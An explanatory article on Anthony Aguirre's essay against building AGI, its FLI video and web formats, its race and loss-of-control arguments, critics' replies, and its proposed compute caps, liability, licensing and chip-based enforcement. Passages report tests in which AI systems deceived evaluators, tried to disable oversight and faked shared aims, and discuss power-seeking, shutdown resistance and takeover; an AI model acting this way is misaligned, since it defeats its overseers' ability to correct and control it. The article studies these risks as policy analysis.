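# Keep the Future Human: the video and interactive version of Anthony Aguirre's essay against AGI

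## What are the video and the interactive version, and how do they present the essay?

*Keep the Future Human* is an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre against building AI that equals or surpasses the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and helped create the forecasting platform Metaculus. He also co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy organisation that now works mostly on the risks of AI. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a write-up of a podcast interview with him, dates FLI to 2014, when advanced AI still looked distant. FLI released the essay in March 2025 with an explainer video and a short interactive summary. The campaign argues that governments should stop companies from building AI this capable, and that controllable AI, which Aguirre calls Tool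 AI, can supply most of the benefits.

The essay predates the campaign. It began as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, a paper that Aguirre (2023) posted to the preprint server arXiv in November of that year, which made the case in six numbered steps. He wrote of "superhuman general-purpose AI" instead of "artificial general intelligence" because he expected ability to rise steadily, without a single breakthrough that would deserve its own name. He defined his proposed limit as an amount of computation, roughly what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time. In March 2025 he rewrote the paper at much greater length, retitled it *Keep the Future Human* and adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" with his own definition.

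In the 2025 text, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. No single person can do this, and Aguirre compares it to the combined abilities of a large group of the best experts. Superintelligence is AI whose abilities go well beyond that group's. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. He adds that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to match it.

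### The formats

FLI offers the argument in several formats, most of them under the same name, and it is easy to take one for another.

The explainer video went online on 6 March 2025 as "We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead (Keep The Future Human)". Its page, Future of Life Institute's *We Can’t Stop AI* (2025), gives the title and date but no narrator, maker, running time, description or transcript. The title is therefore the only firm evidence of how the video frames the case, and the order of its argument is not established. Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) is a separate podcast interview from a week later that runs for more than an hour. Its published outline goes from the speed of AI progress to the monitoring of training runs, but covers only the interview.

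The interactive summary is less documented than the essay or the videos. FLI announced it in its March 2025 newsletter, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, which links to it separately from the full essay and the videos. FLI recommends it as a "helpful interactive summary format" but does not describe its screens, its length or what a user does in it.

A separate web edition lays out the whole essay for reading online. Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Keep The Future Human* divides it into ten chapters, with an executive summary before them and appendixes after. FLI estimates the total reading time at two to three hours, including ten minutes for the executive summary, and tells readers which chapters cover the background, the forecast and the proposal. Each chapter has a one-line teaser, and some of the teasers are more dramatic than the text. The teaser for the definitions chapter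 is a question about what the biggest technology companies are racing to build "behind closed doors", although in the essay Aguirre quotes OpenAI's published definition of AGI and treats the race as public knowledge.

Future of Life Institute's *Acknowledgements* credits Julius Odai, a technologist who had recently taken a course in AI governance, with this edition, and Taylor Jones and Elyse Fulcher with polishing the diagrams. Aguirre also discloses there that he used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT for some editing and for testing his arguments. The site has also held the essay in another layout. In that layout, Aguirre (2025) ends the last chapter of *Keep The Future Human* with a signed appeal to readers to join him, which the arXiv text lacks, and his acknowledgements do not mention Odai.

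The campaign homepage, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human*, is a single page that takes a couple of minutes to read. Under the headline "We must not build AI to replace humans", it has a short statement of the danger, four one-line policy measures, three endorsements and a biography of Aguirre. The institute later added a banner for his next essay, *Control Inversion*.

The campaign's pages differ on whose position the essay represents. The acknowledgements describe it as Aguirre's opinion, which is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) official position but does not replace it. FLI's page for would-be supporters, *Protect what's human*, presents the same essay under the heading "Our plan to keep humans in control". A visitor who arrives through the campaign would reasonably take it for FLI's programme.

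### A title that gives ground

In the video's title, FLI admits that AI cannot be stopped, which is odd given its record. Two years earlier, in March 2023, it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

On the homepage, the Future of Life Institute concedes that nobody can prevent people from building and using AI systems, and adds that nobody should, because the benefits are so large. It makes an exception for AGI, meaning systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy, and says developers must not build those until someone can guarantee that they are secure. Because the demand applies only to AGI, a viewer who likes using a chatbot, or who thinks technical progress is unstoppable, can agree with the concession about AI in general and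 keep listening.

The title is a good opening line for people who watch the video, but it works poorly for those who only see it in a feed. It contains the word AI but not AGI, the term the distinction depends on, so they get the fatalism without the exception. Aguirre set out to attack that fatalism in the essay, and he calls the supposed inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate".

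### Gates and rival species

The campaign's unifying image is a gate. FLI says on the homepage that it is time "to close the gates on AGI and superintelligence", and the newsletter's headline uses the same phrase. The image comes from the 2023 paper, where Aguirre described a single Gate with the AI systems of the day inside it and anything significantly more capable outside. By 2025 the image had changed to plural gates, with full AGI outside them and Tool AI described as AI "inside the Gates".

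As persuasion, the gate presents AGI as a decision, because people open and shut gates. Talk of a race or a wave would not do this. The image leaves the AI industry a large territory to work in on the near side. It also suggests that going through may be irreversible. Aguirre thinks society could always decide to build AGI later, but very probably could not undo it.

The image of a gate also suggests a more definite threshold than Aguirre's essay describes. In the note to his table of AI types, he describes the categories as points along continuous spectra. On policy, he says that sharp lines are harder to draw for AGI than for superintelligence, because general AI already exists and no definition will get everyone to agree on when the threshold has been passed. A regulator would have to choose where to set the limit, and a viewer who had only the image would not know this.

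The second image is of AI as a rival species. Aguirre writes that full AGI would add a new and more capable species of intelligence to the Earth. In his closing chapter, he notes that humans last shared the planet with other minds that talked and built technology some 40,000 years ago, in ice-age Europe, and that the Neanderthals did not survive the encounter. He said at South by Southwest in March 2025 that AGI "is not a tool" but "a competitor", in a clip that the Future of Life Institute republished in its newsletter.

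For superintelligence, Aguirre compares a person in charge of such a system to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws ordered everyone to do what the fern wants, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the order would mean nothing. This comparison is more careful than the species one because it depends only on the difference in scale and doesn't assume that the company is hostile. Comparing AI to a species also implies that it would compete with people. Neanderthals and modern humans had bodies to feed and offspring to raise, and natural selection had shaped both for that contest. An AI system has whatever goals its training and its users give it, so the claim that it would compete with people needs a separate argument. Aguirre argues that any capable agent tends to acquire certain subsidiary goals, but the word "species" lets an audience reach the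 conclusion without hearing that argument.

### The three properties

The most important analytical device is a diagram of three overlapping circles, one for each word in Aguirre's reading of AGI as "autonomous general intelligence." Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is competence at those tasks. Aguirre places both the greatest power and the gravest risk where all three are high, which he calls the triple intersection. In his view, only humans occupied that intersection in early 2025.

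To use the diagram, take a system and ask of each property whether the system has it to a high degree. Aguirre scatters enough examples through the essay to fill every region:

| System | High autonomy | High generality | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Capable but limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
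| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes, at driving |
| Passive chatbot built on a top model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A self-driving car steers, brakes and picks its route on its own, so it belongs in the autonomy circle, but it falls outside the generality circle because it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. Aguirre would leave it under the rules that already govern such cars, with no extra legal liability. He notes that driving is less narrow than it looks, because a car needs a good deal of knowledge about the world to drive reliably in traffic.

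Aguirre's essay classifies AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, as capable, narrow and very controllable, which places it only in the diagram's intelligence circle. According to TWiT's summary of his interview, which an AI system drafted and people edited, he cited AlphaGo alongside self-driving cars as an example of significant autonomy within a narrow domain. Both descriptions are defensible, since the program chooses every move itself but can do nothing beyond the board. However, they put AlphaGo in different places on the diagram, which has no scale for autonomy that would settle the matter. Although this ambiguity hardly matters for a Go program, it would matter a great deal for a commercial product whose maker wanted to stay out of the strictest legal category.

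A chatbot that answers questions on any subject at a high level, then waits for the next question, is the hard case for the diagram. It sits where generality and intelligence overlap and lacks only autonomy, which may be the easiest of the three to add. Developers can wrap a language model in software that lets it plan, call other programs and act on the results. In a table of abilities that current models lacked, Aguirre gave a 90 per cent chance that known techniques of this kind, combined with existing models, would bring the ability to pursue goals up to human level. He gave 5 per cent to making models larger and 5 per cent to new research. In a footnote he adds that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The diagram is therefore good for classifying systems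 at a given time, but less useful for predicting whether they will stay in the same category.

The definition of AGI is also the part of the essay that shortens best. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute defines AGI in half a sentence as "the convergence of autonomy, generality, and intelligence". This omits the word "high", which the essay puts before each property. Without that word, the many systems that have a little of all three would count as AGI.

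### The endorsements

Three people endorse the essay on the homepage. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises it as a path that protects both innovation and national security. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, recommends it to anyone who cares about people and calls it the most actionable approach to AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarizes it as saying that building AGI is suicidal, that people do it for the benefits, and that the benefits are available without AGI.

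Russell's version is probably the most efficient summary that FLI has published, but it is blunter than the essay because the word "suicidal" leaves out Aguirre's exception. Aguirre allows that AGI could go well if its builders proceed carefully, keep it under control by agreement among many parties and prevent it from growing into superintelligence, though he thinks present circumstances rule this out. All three endorsements are for the essay, and FLI prints none for the video or the interactive summary.

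### What a short format gains and loses

The essay explains how developers train neural networks, presents a table of AI types and lists at length what current models can and cannot do before it reaches the three properties. The homepage puts the conclusion in its headline and the definition a few lines below. That order is better for somebody deciding whether to care, who is also more likely to spend two minutes than two or three hours.

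The homepage's main omission is the essay's hedges. There the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its four measures as politically feasible and possible with today's technology, provided that people act at once. In the essay Aguirre also insists that the plan can be done, but he calls it quite challenging and spends a page on the drawbacks of its central part, the limits on compute. He admits that without AGI the cure for all diseases would take longer to arrive, and that "this is a real cost". He answers "a clear...maybe" when he asks whether society could manage even powerful Tool AI, while the homepage credits Tool AI with "extraordinary benefits" and adds no qualification. The homepage does keep one important condition, that the ban should last until someone can guarantee security, so its readers would still know that FLI is not asking for a ban in all circumstances.

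The definition of AGI also varies from page to page. Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because people's abilities differ enormously and a machine will be far better than them at some tasks and worse at others. Yet the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for the essay's creative contest, *Creative Contest*, equates AGI with "human-level AI", and FLI's page for supporters describes it as AI that can do more or less everything a human can. These are much lower bars than the combined ability of top experts. A reader who visits more than one page could come away thinking that FLI wants to ban something that already exists, or something decades off, depending on which definition they remember.

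FLI seems to have wanted further adaptations of the essay. When it launched the contest in September 2025, half a year after the video, the entries it invited included an animated explainer, a video essay of 10 to 15 minutes covering all the main arguments, and the figures and diagrams that the essay "should have had but didn't".

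## Why does it say that AGI should not be built?

Aguirre's case against AGI is a chain of claims. AGI may be only a few years away, companies and governments are racing to build it, and the race can end in only four ways. Three of them lead to catastrophic war or to AI taking over, so someone has to stop the race. On the campaign homepage, Keep the Future Human, FLI gives only the conclusion, that unchecked development "will almost inevitably lead to human replacement". The reasoning is in the essay's seventh chapter, Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*

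### How close AGI might be

In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, Aguirre reports that forecasters with good records gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving within one to two years and 50 per cent within two to five. He took the figures from Metaculus, the platform he helped create, which had separate questions on "weak" and "full" AGI. The two ends of each range are presumably the forecasts for these two questions. His qualifier "by some definition" matters because weak AGI falls well short of the combined ability of top experts.

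Counting from March 2025, the forecast reaches a 25 per cent chance of AGI between March 2026 and March 2027, and a 50 per cent chance between March 2027 and March 2030. It is too early to judge the 50 per cent figure, and one outcome could not refute the 25 per cent figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a later forecast consistent with both, arguing in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits his group's scenario *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But this is a single group that shares Aguirre's alarm, so its forecast is weaker evidence than an up-to-date average of many forecasters would be.

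Aguirre's table of missing abilities, in the full essay that the Future of Life Institute published, also suggests that AGI is near. He puts the chance that sentience would need new research at 85 per cent, but he does not think AI needs sentience to speed up AI development. He concludes that developers are on track to build AGI, and that with so much money and talent at work "we should not bet on failure".

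He goes further and writes that the vast majority of experts no longer find it tenable that AGI is decades away, but he cites no survey for this. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even the slower end of the forecasters' range leaves little time to legislate. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force.

### The race and its four endings

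Companies race, in Aguirre's account, because AGI could replace workers one for one, and labour costs are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. Governments race because they fear that a rival will gain an advantage they can never recover from. He cites a US congressional commission that recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. He then lists the possible endings:

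1. Agreement or outside force stops the race.
2. One side builds AGI and stops the others.
3. The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.
4. Several sides keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

To reach the second ending, the first country or company to build AGI must also stop its rivals, who would otherwise soon have it too. Aguirre goes through the ways of doing this in his footnotes. Military force means war, and a cyberattack means escalation and then war. He calls talking rivals into giving up "magical thinking" and is just as scornful of buying them out. A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its power for good also has a strong reason to steal or sabotage the system first, which leads to the third ending. In the fourth, everyone builds as fast as possible and with the least care, so either AI ends up in control or several hostile powers each command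 something extremely dangerous.

The list leaves out a stalemate between rivals. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, and then lived with a rival arsenal for decades. To rule out a similar stalemate, Aguirre has to show that AGI differs from the bomb, either because a small lead would quickly become permanent or because nobody could keep control of AGI. His argument therefore depends mostly on his claims about control and self-improvement.

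Deterrence is another option. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence. This would stop such attempts without a treaty, and perhaps without a war. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, compares the proposal to nuclear deterrence and doubts that preparing cyberattacks on data centres is clearly a good idea. Aguirre would probably see such attacks as the first step towards his third ending. Which of them is right depends on whether states can detect each other's projects and keep the sabotage small.

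### Two routes to losing control

People could also lose control more gently, by delegating decisions to AGI. A chief executive whose competitors take advice from AGI will have to take it too, and so will a commander whose enemy uses AI to help command. The advice keeps proving good, and eventually the human's only job is to click "yes, go ahead". No AI has seized control in this scenario, but Aguirre thinks people could no more turn the systems off than they could turn off oil companies or the internet.

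However, people can delegate a decision without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a human overseer needs enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation can keep the formal authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. But people don't have to approve every action to stay in control. They can limit a system's permissions, monitor it automatically and rehearse what to do when it fails. Aguirre's conclusion follows only if competition also pushes people to remove these safeguards. That is plausible where safeguards slow things down, and less so where customers or insurers insist on them.

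Humans could also lose control because an AI seizes it. Even an AI with a harmless goal, such as making money or reducing pollution, will do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. Aguirre infers that any highly competent agent will seek power and resist shutdown. He points to tests in which AI systems deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and pretended to share their trainers' aims. He also counts ChatGPT's refusal to help mix a poison as an early loss of control, which is a poor example because OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. The tests are much better evidence, because in them the systems worked against their overseers.

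In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the general premise. Leading arguments for AI takeover rely on the idea that power is useful for many goals. Even if it is, he argues, a trained system may not seek it, just as most people who would benefit from more money do not devote their lives to getting it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to make the more hopeful prediction that even an AGI with goals unlike ours would probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way. Aguirre allows that a world full of uncontrolled AI might turn out well for humans, but objects that "it wouldn't be our world". Peaceful AI would address the fear of extinction but not that objection.

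Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to make AGI reliably do what people want, a problem researchers call alignment. He argues that training a system to say the right things isn't enough, because a psychopath also knows how he is supposed to behave.

Aguirre also thinks that making AGI obedient would not be enough. An obedient AGI would still frighten its owner's rivals, and companies could still use it to replace workers and concentrate wealth. People could also still hand over decisions they no longer understand. Roman Yampolskiy makes this last point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argues that if a friendly superintelligence knows better than its users what will make them happy and safe, then it is the one in control.

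Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they want AI to have duties like those of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness about its actions and informed consent for important decisions. Patients keep a real say over operations they could never perform, but they can get a second opinion from another doctor and judge both opinions against medicine's long record. Aguirre worries that a far more capable adviser could have made an equally convincing case for a different decision, and the person consenting would not know.

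### The fern and Ashby's law

The comparison with a fern in charge of General Motors makes the same point about scale, but it leaves out that humans would build AGI, whereas ferns did not help found General Motors. Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that humans will control many aspects of how they build new agents.

Aguirre responds in a footnote to AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but in the end the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. The analogy is persuasive about instructions passed up a chain, but less so about training, because there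 the builders shape what the next agent cares about. Aguirre would reply that they do not know how to do this reliably.

Conitzer, in *Ant Aligned Humans*, reverses the comparison and asks how humans might do what ants want, as ants understand it. In one of his scenarios, the humans fail to stop a disease that they could have contained if they had tried to learn about the world. Controlling a powerful helper by keeping it within its master's understanding wastes much of its power, even when the helper is willing.

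Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In his summary, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. This is stronger than what the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed. His law concerns a regulator that protects certain essential variables from disturbances. In the simplest case, D different disturbances can occur, the regulator has R possible responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain, and the regulator would need 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

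A controller has to counter only the disturbances that affect what it is meant to control. The air in a room contains something like 10^27 molecules, but a thermostat can keep it warm with one switch because the people in the room care about the temperature, not each molecule. Similarly, people would need to keep only certain things, such as their survival and political freedom, within acceptable limits, rather than counter everything a superintelligence could do.

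That is still a lot to ask. Unlike the air a thermostat regulates, an AI with conflicting goals would look for actions that people had no response to. Shutting it down would counter almost any disturbance, but only if people noticed the trouble in time and the AI could not interfere with the switch. Ashby's law suggests that controlling a superintelligence would be hard, but it does not show that control is impossible. Aguirre writes in the main text that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact", but he describes the evidence more accurately in a footnote, where he admits that the formal results are less thorough than that suggests and that some very carefully built system might have provable safety properties.

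### *Control Inversion*

Aguirre later argued in *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 13 November 2025, that superintelligence would take power from the people who build it. He defines control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This definition is a firmer basis for his argument than the knobs and dials, because none of these abilities requires people to match the system's every move.

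Aguirre gives three reasons why attempts to keep AGI under human control would fail. People would be working against a system that is faster and more strategic than they are. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and too deeply for people to have much meaningful control over it. Competition, pressure to delegate to AI, and the chance that AI will spread by itself also weaken any safeguards.

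The second reason comes with a better analogy than the fern, a human chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025) describes how the staff mean well but find ways around her, because waiting for her would bring the company to a halt. The analogy doesn't depend on malice or strange goals, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found it "quite persuasive". Still, real boards meet only a few times a year and manage to sack executives, because courts, banks and regulators will enforce the decision. A slow human overseer of superintelligence would need something equally fast and trustworthy on her side.

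This is why Aguirre thinks the winner of the race gains nothing. A tool adds to its owner's power because the owner decides how to use it. Once the system makes the decisions, it holds the power, and winning the race only determines which country releases it. He does see a narrow way forward, using formally verified systems whose abilities developers expand gradually and with extreme care, but he says it would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

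### Would AGI become superintelligence?

Aguirre concedes that AGI at roughly human level might be manageable, since the world already has many clever and wilful people. Much of his case against AGI therefore depends on it becoming superintelligence. He describes a series of feedback loops, each faster than the last. Investment pays for better hardware over years, AI helps people design models over one or two years, and AI systems write their own tools in days or weeks. In the last loop, they improve themselves without human help, which he marked as "not yet possible" in March 2025.

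The earlier loops are slowed because new hardware takes years to develop, training runs are complicated, and somebody has to check the data that AI systems generate. Aguirre lists the timescale and limiting factors of the last loop as unknown, so the speed of any runaway is a guess. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that the step from AGI to superintelligence would be much quicker than people commonly assume, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. But he writes that people could still hold AGI back, especially if a few parties controlled it and felt no pressure to race each other. His prediction of a runaway therefore depends partly on competition, and it is weaker if governments have already slowed the race.

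The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even methods that work. They also distinguish intelligence from power. Good tools already make people far more capable, and they predict that AI will not greatly outdo trained humans at tasks such as forecasting elections. Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI through audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access, and they expect companies to avoid AI they cannot control because it would make too many costly mistakes.

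Their best point against Aguirre is that an AI has to prove itself in small jobs before anyone gives it large ones, so people have many chances to catch a system that grabs power. But a system that behaves well until it has a large job would not be caught this way, and the tests of deception make that possibility worrying. Programmers also took up coding agents quickly, which is evidence against the prediction that adoption will take decades, at least in software. Adoption may well be slower in hospitals and power grids.

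### Would stopping hand the lead to China?

Aguirre himself notes that whenever anyone proposes a halt, Americans object that China will rush ahead, and the Chinese say the same of the United States. He agrees that no country will stop alone while it thinks this way. His main reply is that the prize is an illusion, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the US government could control an AI that escapes human control. He compares the situation to the late Cold War, when both sides accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war and began to cut their arsenals. He wants the United States and China each to decide, in their own interest, not to build superintelligence, and then to agree on limits they can verify.

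The reply changes the incentives to race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If even the winner would lose control of AGI, a government that races alone brings disaster on itself too, so each government does better to hold back if the other does. But for both to hold back, each has to believe this and believe that the other does too. A government that thinks it has a good chance of keeping control may still prefer to race.

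The reply is also weaker for AI that falls short of superintelligence. Aguirre calls secure Tool AI a source of national power, so a country with the best controllable systems would have an advantage over its rivals. Nobody knows exactly where controllable AI ends, so a government with good reasons to race towards that point could overshoot it.

The AI Futures Project has proposed something less drastic. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Companies in several countries would slowly keep working towards superintelligence. Both governments would have to concede less than under a ban, because neither would have to give up superintelligence. But the plan would not satisfy Aguirre, who objects to AI replacing people as well as to the danger. In the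 slowed-down future that Rodriguez and Cox describe in their July 2026 interview about the plan, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

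## What does it propose instead, and could that work?

Only the essay gives the thresholds, legal rules and means of enforcement behind the homepage's four measures. In it, Aguirre also describes the AI he wants companies to build instead.

### Tool AI

Tool AI is AI that people can meaningfully control and that doesn't combine all three of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, Aguirre treats systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them if people worked hard to manage them. He doesn't claim that tools are safe, but he distinguishes a chainsaw, which can hurt people, from a pet tiger, which is inherently dangerous.

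Meaningful control means that people make the important decisions themselves and that developers guarantee limits on what a system can do when it acts alone. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number and a reason to believe it, like the mean time between failures that engineers publish for safety-critical equipment. Nobody yet knows how to calculate such a number for a large language model, so the guarantee is still an aspiration.

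Aguirre would connect limited parts to get general ability without building a general agent. In drug research, for example, one narrow model might predict the shapes of proteins and another might propose molecules. A general model of roughly human ability could explain the results, ordinary software could log each step, and a chemist would choose what to test. Aguirre wants the parts to communicate in a form people can follow, even if a less readable form would be more efficient. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) has a similar design, with many small expert models instead of one enormous one. The AI recommends and shows its evidence, and a person makes any high-stakes decision and takes moral responsibility for it.

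The weakness of this design is that control depends on how people connect the parts. If the laboratory replaces the chemist with a program that picks the next experiment, the same parts become a capable, general and autonomous system. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the whole system as customers use it.

Aguirre thinks the world "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. He points to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, which he says used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Scientists also want general models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reports in its *Data Insights* series that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools. This is evidence against relying on narrow systems, but not against Aguirre's broader category of Tool AI, which can include a language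 model that waits for instructions.

Aguirre responds to the concern that his plan would delay cures for diseases by arguing that almost everyone could still enjoy AGI's benefits if it came later and safely. But roughly 60 million people die each year, and those who die during the delay would miss those benefits. He also expects even Tool AI to displace a lot of labour, and thinks governments will probably have to provide some form of universal basic income or assets. He would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, though this would hinder open development.

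Aguirre thinks tools are probably manageable, but his most important qualification is that this holds "at least as long as they stay comparable in power and capability" to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Developers have since built systems well beyond that level.

### The four measures

In the full essay from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre first proposes that developers report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. They would begin with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic record to each output. The total includes every computation that could have changed the output, from preparing the data to running the model. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training counts too. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

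The second measure is a pair of hard caps on computation, initially 10^27 FLOP for the total behind any output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate. Governments could adjust both. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence, and admits that they are unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless governments set them quite low.

For AGI he relies more on liability. Legislators would classify building or running a system strong in all three properties as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers explosives, and strict liability would apply. Suppose such a system wipes a hospital's records. The hospital would have to prove only that the system caused the harm. Ordinary rules would usually require it to prove that somebody was at fault, which is hard when nobody understands why the system acted as it did. Liability would also be joint and several, so the hospital could recover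 the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the bill. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could order dangerous work to stop.

A safe harbour would let developers return to the ordinary rules by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it stays below a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. The test for "passive" is demanding, because the system must remain largely unable to act alone even after modest modification. Many chatbots would fail it because developers can easily turn them into agents.

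The fourth measure is licensing, in five tiers. A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
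| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban on the fourth tier would last until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap. Aguirre would license the third tier, AGI, under very strict conditions. This is milder than the campaign's slogans, since a company that could guarantee safety would be allowed to build AGI below the caps.

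The third tier also starts lower than Aguirre's definition of AGI suggests. To count as strong in intelligence, a general system must match human experts across a broad range of tasks, and he lists o3, an OpenAI model he knew of in March 2025, as strong enough. A system counts as strong in autonomy if people can easily make it carry out tasks with many steps. By these criteria, the leading coding agents of 2026 may already belong in the third tier, though none of them equals a large group of top experts. Their makers could dispute this. In a November 2026 report listed in its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks and found that none met its standard for an employee.

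### Enforcement through chips

Software is easy to copy and move across borders, so Aguirre would enforce the caps through hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them or build hardware from them. Governments would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of companies to check that everyone keeps to the caps.

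The chips could do much of the checking. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, much as a modern phone does. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could then use several controls:

- It could license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops until it receives new permission.
- It could give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster.
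- It could locate a chip by timing its replies. A signed reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

Several governors could share this power, so that a large cluster would need signatures from both the US and Chinese governments, for example. In Aguirre's example, the United States first asks companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap, then introduces licensing within about a year. It negotiates a treaty with China and other chip-making countries, and together they set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members deny advanced chips to countries that don't join.

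That last threat is weaker against a country that makes its own chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. An earlier record holder had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, so 7 per cent of Colossus 2 should equal at least 49,000. Aguirre equates his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s. The Huawei site is about fifty times over that threshold, so China would have to join willingly.

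Chips already in use are less of a problem than they seem. Aguirre thinks software updates could add many of the controls to them, and rapid growth would soon make them a minority. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold before a new rule would account for 40 per cent of total computing power after one year and 16 per cent after two. Tampering is a harder problem. Phone security mostly has to defeat thieves, but a government with thousands of chips in its own buildings could spend years trying to break the controls.

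### How long would the caps hold?

A system running at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the total cap of 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, or in 58 days if training had already used half the total. The count stops where a person significantly changes the input, so the total cap most restricts systems that run for months without human involvement.

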